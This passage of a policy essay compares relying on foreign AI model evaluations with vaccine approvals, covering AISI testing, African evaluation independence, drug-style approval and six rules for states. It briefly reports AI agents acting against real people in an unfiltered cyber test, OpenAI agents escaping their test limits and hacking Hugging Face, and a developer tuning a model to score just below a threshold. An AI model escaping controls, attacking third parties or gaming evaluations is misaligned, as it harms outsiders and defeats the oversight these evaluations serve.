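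A further problem is that testing a model without its safeguards shows what an attacker could do after defeating them, but reveals little about how hard they are to defeat. In August, AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained action against real people and organizations during a cyber test. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters to find out what the models could do at full strength. It pointed out that the public does not get the models in this form.

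The incident also shows that testing can be dangerous, which gives developers a legitimate reason to be careful about who tests their models. Evaluators therefore need secure facilities as well as skilled staff, which makes it harder for a small country to set up its own institute.

AISI's directors gave a broader warning on 29 November in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they wrote that current safety techniques have significant limitations and saw "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems". In another passage, the directors reported that companies now use AI to build their next models, and that there is evidence of this speeding up development. That passage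 appears in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), a transcript of the prime minister's appearance before a parliamentary committee.

The letter is a judgement about the future, and it expresses high uncertainty about whether AI will outrun human control. It does not cast doubt on what AISI measured in April. It matters to a relying state because even an excellent report on a model with working safeguards is weak evidence about the next model. If AI speeds up its own development, each report will also be useful for less time.

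### Who gets to run the tests

South Africa could question foreign opinion of the AstraZeneca vaccine because researchers there had run their own trial. Few countries could do the same for an AI model. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines who controls AI evaluations, rather than who takes part in them. It covers 12 African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025 and three joint tests by an international network of government AI institutes. Three researchers separately classified each African project and then settled their disagreements.

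Kenya is the network's only African member. In an early 2025 test of how models handle different languages, its institute labelled answers in Kiswahili and wrote the analysis of them. It took a larger role in a test of AI agents that July, building new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. But the public record does not show Kenya running a model in any of the tests. Britain and Singapore led the July test, and the lead institutes ran Kenya's tasks and provided the scoring tools.

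The automated scoring in the July test was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya had speakers who could spot scoring errors in Kiswahili, but it had little control over the tools that produced them. The study cannot show that Kenya's limited role caused the errors.

Money does not fully explain who runs the tests, since Canada, a rich country, also has no documented model runs in the three exercises. Either country may have chosen its role, and Adan and colleagues acknowledge that published reports may leave out some of what participants did. They also found that African teams had at most partial independence when they designed a project but did not control the computing and model access it needed. This follows partly from the study's definition of independence, which includes the ability to run and repeat tests.

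Taking part in a joint test does not enable a relying state to test the next model by itself. Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant get direct access to the models and computing, on written terms that last several years. They also recommend that each lead at least one group of tasks, including the scoring, and be free to publish its results and reuse the tools. A country on those terms could check whether a foreign assessment of a model holds in its own languages and for the frauds common there. It would still need outside help with the most dangerous tests.

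### Should AI have drug-style approval?

Some people want to go beyond borrowed assessments and require approval before a model's release, as for medicines. Carpenter and Ezell define this kind of regulation as mandatory testing and a government veto. The two parts reinforce each other, because a company that needs the regulator's permission has a strong reason to test thoroughly. AISI tests models but cannot veto their release, which is one reason its access to them is insecure.

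Their main doubts are about whether AI meets the conditions that make drug approval work:

- **A stable product.** A drug is a particular molecule, so evidence from thousands of patients concerns the same thing. Developers and their customers can alter an AI model with further training or connect it to new tools, and it is unclear when the result counts as a new product.
- **Known harms.** Regulators know to look for liver damage, and trials are large enough to estimate how often it happens. AI testers mostly look for dangers that somebody has already imagined. Banks' stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis had the same weakness, because they did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.
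- **Visible development.** Drug trials involve hospitals, funders and outside scientists, so a company can hardly hide one. An AI company can train and test a model internally, and thieves could steal a dangerous model before anyone applies to release it.
- **Enforcement.** Companies could move to countries with weaker rules. The huge amounts of computing needed to train frontier models may make secret projects easier to detect.

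Only some of these objections apply to a system like WHO's emergency listing. A listing has no veto to enforce, and a state relying on it does not need a legal definition of a new model, although it does need to know which version the evaluator tested. But the poor understanding of AI's harms is as serious a problem for an adviser as for a regulator with a veto.

Carpenter and Ezell do not think these problems are permanent. When American drug regulation began in 1906, the government could not veto most medicines. It began requiring review before sale in the 1930s and proof of effectiveness in 1962, as testing methods improved and crises exposed gaps. Advisory reports on AI could be a similar early step. But Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that a catastrophe could happen before governments have learned enough.

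A different objection is that requiring approval can do harm by delaying useful products. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* responds to Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, who said the administration was considering releasing advanced models only once they were "proven safe". The article points out that the FDA first approved the heart drug propranolol three years after Europe did, and took another decade to approve it for high blood pressure and angina. It cites estimates that delays to this group of drugs caused thousands of deaths a year. It argues that officials get blamed for approving a harmful product but not for deaths that occur while a good one awaits approval.

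The point about blame is persuasive, and the mpox vaccine delays were a recent example of harm that nobody was held accountable for. But the article counts the good drugs that regulators delayed without counting the bad ones they stopped. It also compares the 10 to 15 years a drug takes from discovery to registration with the 10 to 15 months a typical AI model lasts, but most of those years are spent developing and testing the drug, not waiting for the regulator's decision. WHO listed the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine 41 days after receiving the first data.

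Two further arguments in the article apply mainly to compulsory approval. The first is that large companies can handle paperwork that would stop start-ups and universities. The second is that, in the United States, requiring a licence for a tool that produces speech might violate the First Amendment. The article still supports voluntary testing, shared information and early access for cyber defenders. Its case against a veto is compatible with a fast advisory assessment.

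Others see the pandemic as evidence that governments can be both quick and careful. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, cite Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that helped develop COVID-19 vaccines within a year. The government paid companies to begin manufacturing before approval, tied the money to milestones and involved regulators throughout. The vaccines still went through all three phases of clinical trials.

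Running steps in parallel would help with AI too. Evaluators could start while a developer is still training a model, instead of waiting for a finished version shortly before launch. But the claim that speed did not compromise quality is too strong. The trials were too small to reveal the rare blood clots, and the Baltimore plant contaminated a batch. The precedent better supports the claim that fast decisions can work when somebody keeps checking afterwards.

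Al Ramiah and colleagues recognize that the vaccine precedent is also limited because almost everyone wanted an effective vaccine. An AI developer, by contrast, may not want a test that could reveal a danger and reduce its sales.

### Six rules for relying in a hurry

The vaccine and AI cases suggest six rules for a state that must quickly rely on someone else's assessment. The rules are based on only a few cases, and there is a serious objection to each.

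Governments should decide in advance what will trigger action, as India did for foreign vaccines in April 2021. For AI, a government could name the institutes it trusts and the findings that would lead it to warn companies, delay its own purchases or restrict a service.

A badly chosen trigger can be worse than none. Meeting Hungary's threshold of a million vaccinated people was little evidence that a vaccine was safe. With AI, a developer might also adjust a model to score just below a threshold. A government can limit the damage by tying the trigger only to small, reversible steps and leaving larger decisions to someone's judgement.

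An evaluator should have to state the limits of its assessment. WHO's announcement of the Sinovac listing left out its advisers' doubts about the vaccine's use in older people, and British ministers left out AISI's caveat about well-defended systems. A report should state which version of the AI model the evaluator tested, with which safeguards, and what it did not examine.

Readers may ignore the stated limits of an AI evaluation or mistake them for evidence of harm, which was also a risk with the low confidence ratings for Sinopharm. A detailed list of untested weaknesses might also help attackers. The public version of the evaluation should therefore state which decisions the evidence cannot support, such as judging a well-defended bank to be safe. The evaluator can give governments the technical details privately.

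A WHO listing generally lasts 12 months, but an AI assessment should expire sooner. AISI's April results for Mythos Preview were out of date by May. AISI also found that recent open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. A restriction on a closed model may achieve little after half a year, because attackers can download a similar open-weight model. An AI assessment could expire after three months, or as soon as the developer changes the model substantially.

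Evaluators may not have the staff to repeat so many tests. Even well-established regulators struggle with follow-up. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had met only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies. If hospitals had to stop using a model when its assessment expired, governments would be tempted to renew the assessment without checking the model again. A milder rule would let existing users continue but bar public bodies from signing new contracts for the model until it was reassessed.

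**The evaluator should be required to pass on new findings.** South Africa waited about two months to learn which Johnson & Johnson batches the Baltimore contamination had affected. Countries learned even less from WHO's notice suspending Covaxin. Rules for AI incidents are still unsettled in Britain. After OpenAI agents escaped their test limits in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, the chair of the House of Commons science committee asked the government what reporting requirements applied and whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

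A company that expects AISI to share every weakness with dozens of governments may refuse to show AISI its next model. Early disclosure could also help criminals exploit a weakness before anyone has fixed it. Evaluators could agree with developers beforehand that, when they find a weakness, they will immediately tell relying states which version is affected and what to do about it, then share the details after a fixed period. Some developers would probably still object.

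**A second evaluator can find problems that the first did not report.** Russian inspectors did not criticise two Sputnik V factories, but Brazilian inspectors found critical deficiencies there soon afterwards. For AI, the joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 at least meant that the verdict did not depend on one government.

Evaluations by two institutes may not be independent, however, because the institutes may share tasks, software and assumptions, and a developer can restrict both. A second full evaluation would also take time that a state may not have. The second evaluator would be more useful doing a different job, such as testing the safeguards while the first measures hacking ability. Kenya's institute could test the models for fraud in Kiswahili if it had direct access to them. If the two evaluators disagreed, the state would at least know where the evidence was uncertain.

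**Governments need to be able to withdraw acceptance.** WHO could suspend UN supplies of Covaxin after its inspection, and South Africa could refuse the suspect Johnson & Johnson batches. A government that adopts an AI model can withdraw only if its contracts let it stop using the model and it has a working alternative for essential services.

Governments can also act too quickly, as the Democratic Republic of the Congo did when it copied Europe's AstraZeneca pause. A government may also accept carelessly if it knows it can withdraw its acceptance later. Withdrawal is of little use against models with open weights, so the state has to do most of its work on them before publication, by preparing defences during whatever notice the developer gives.
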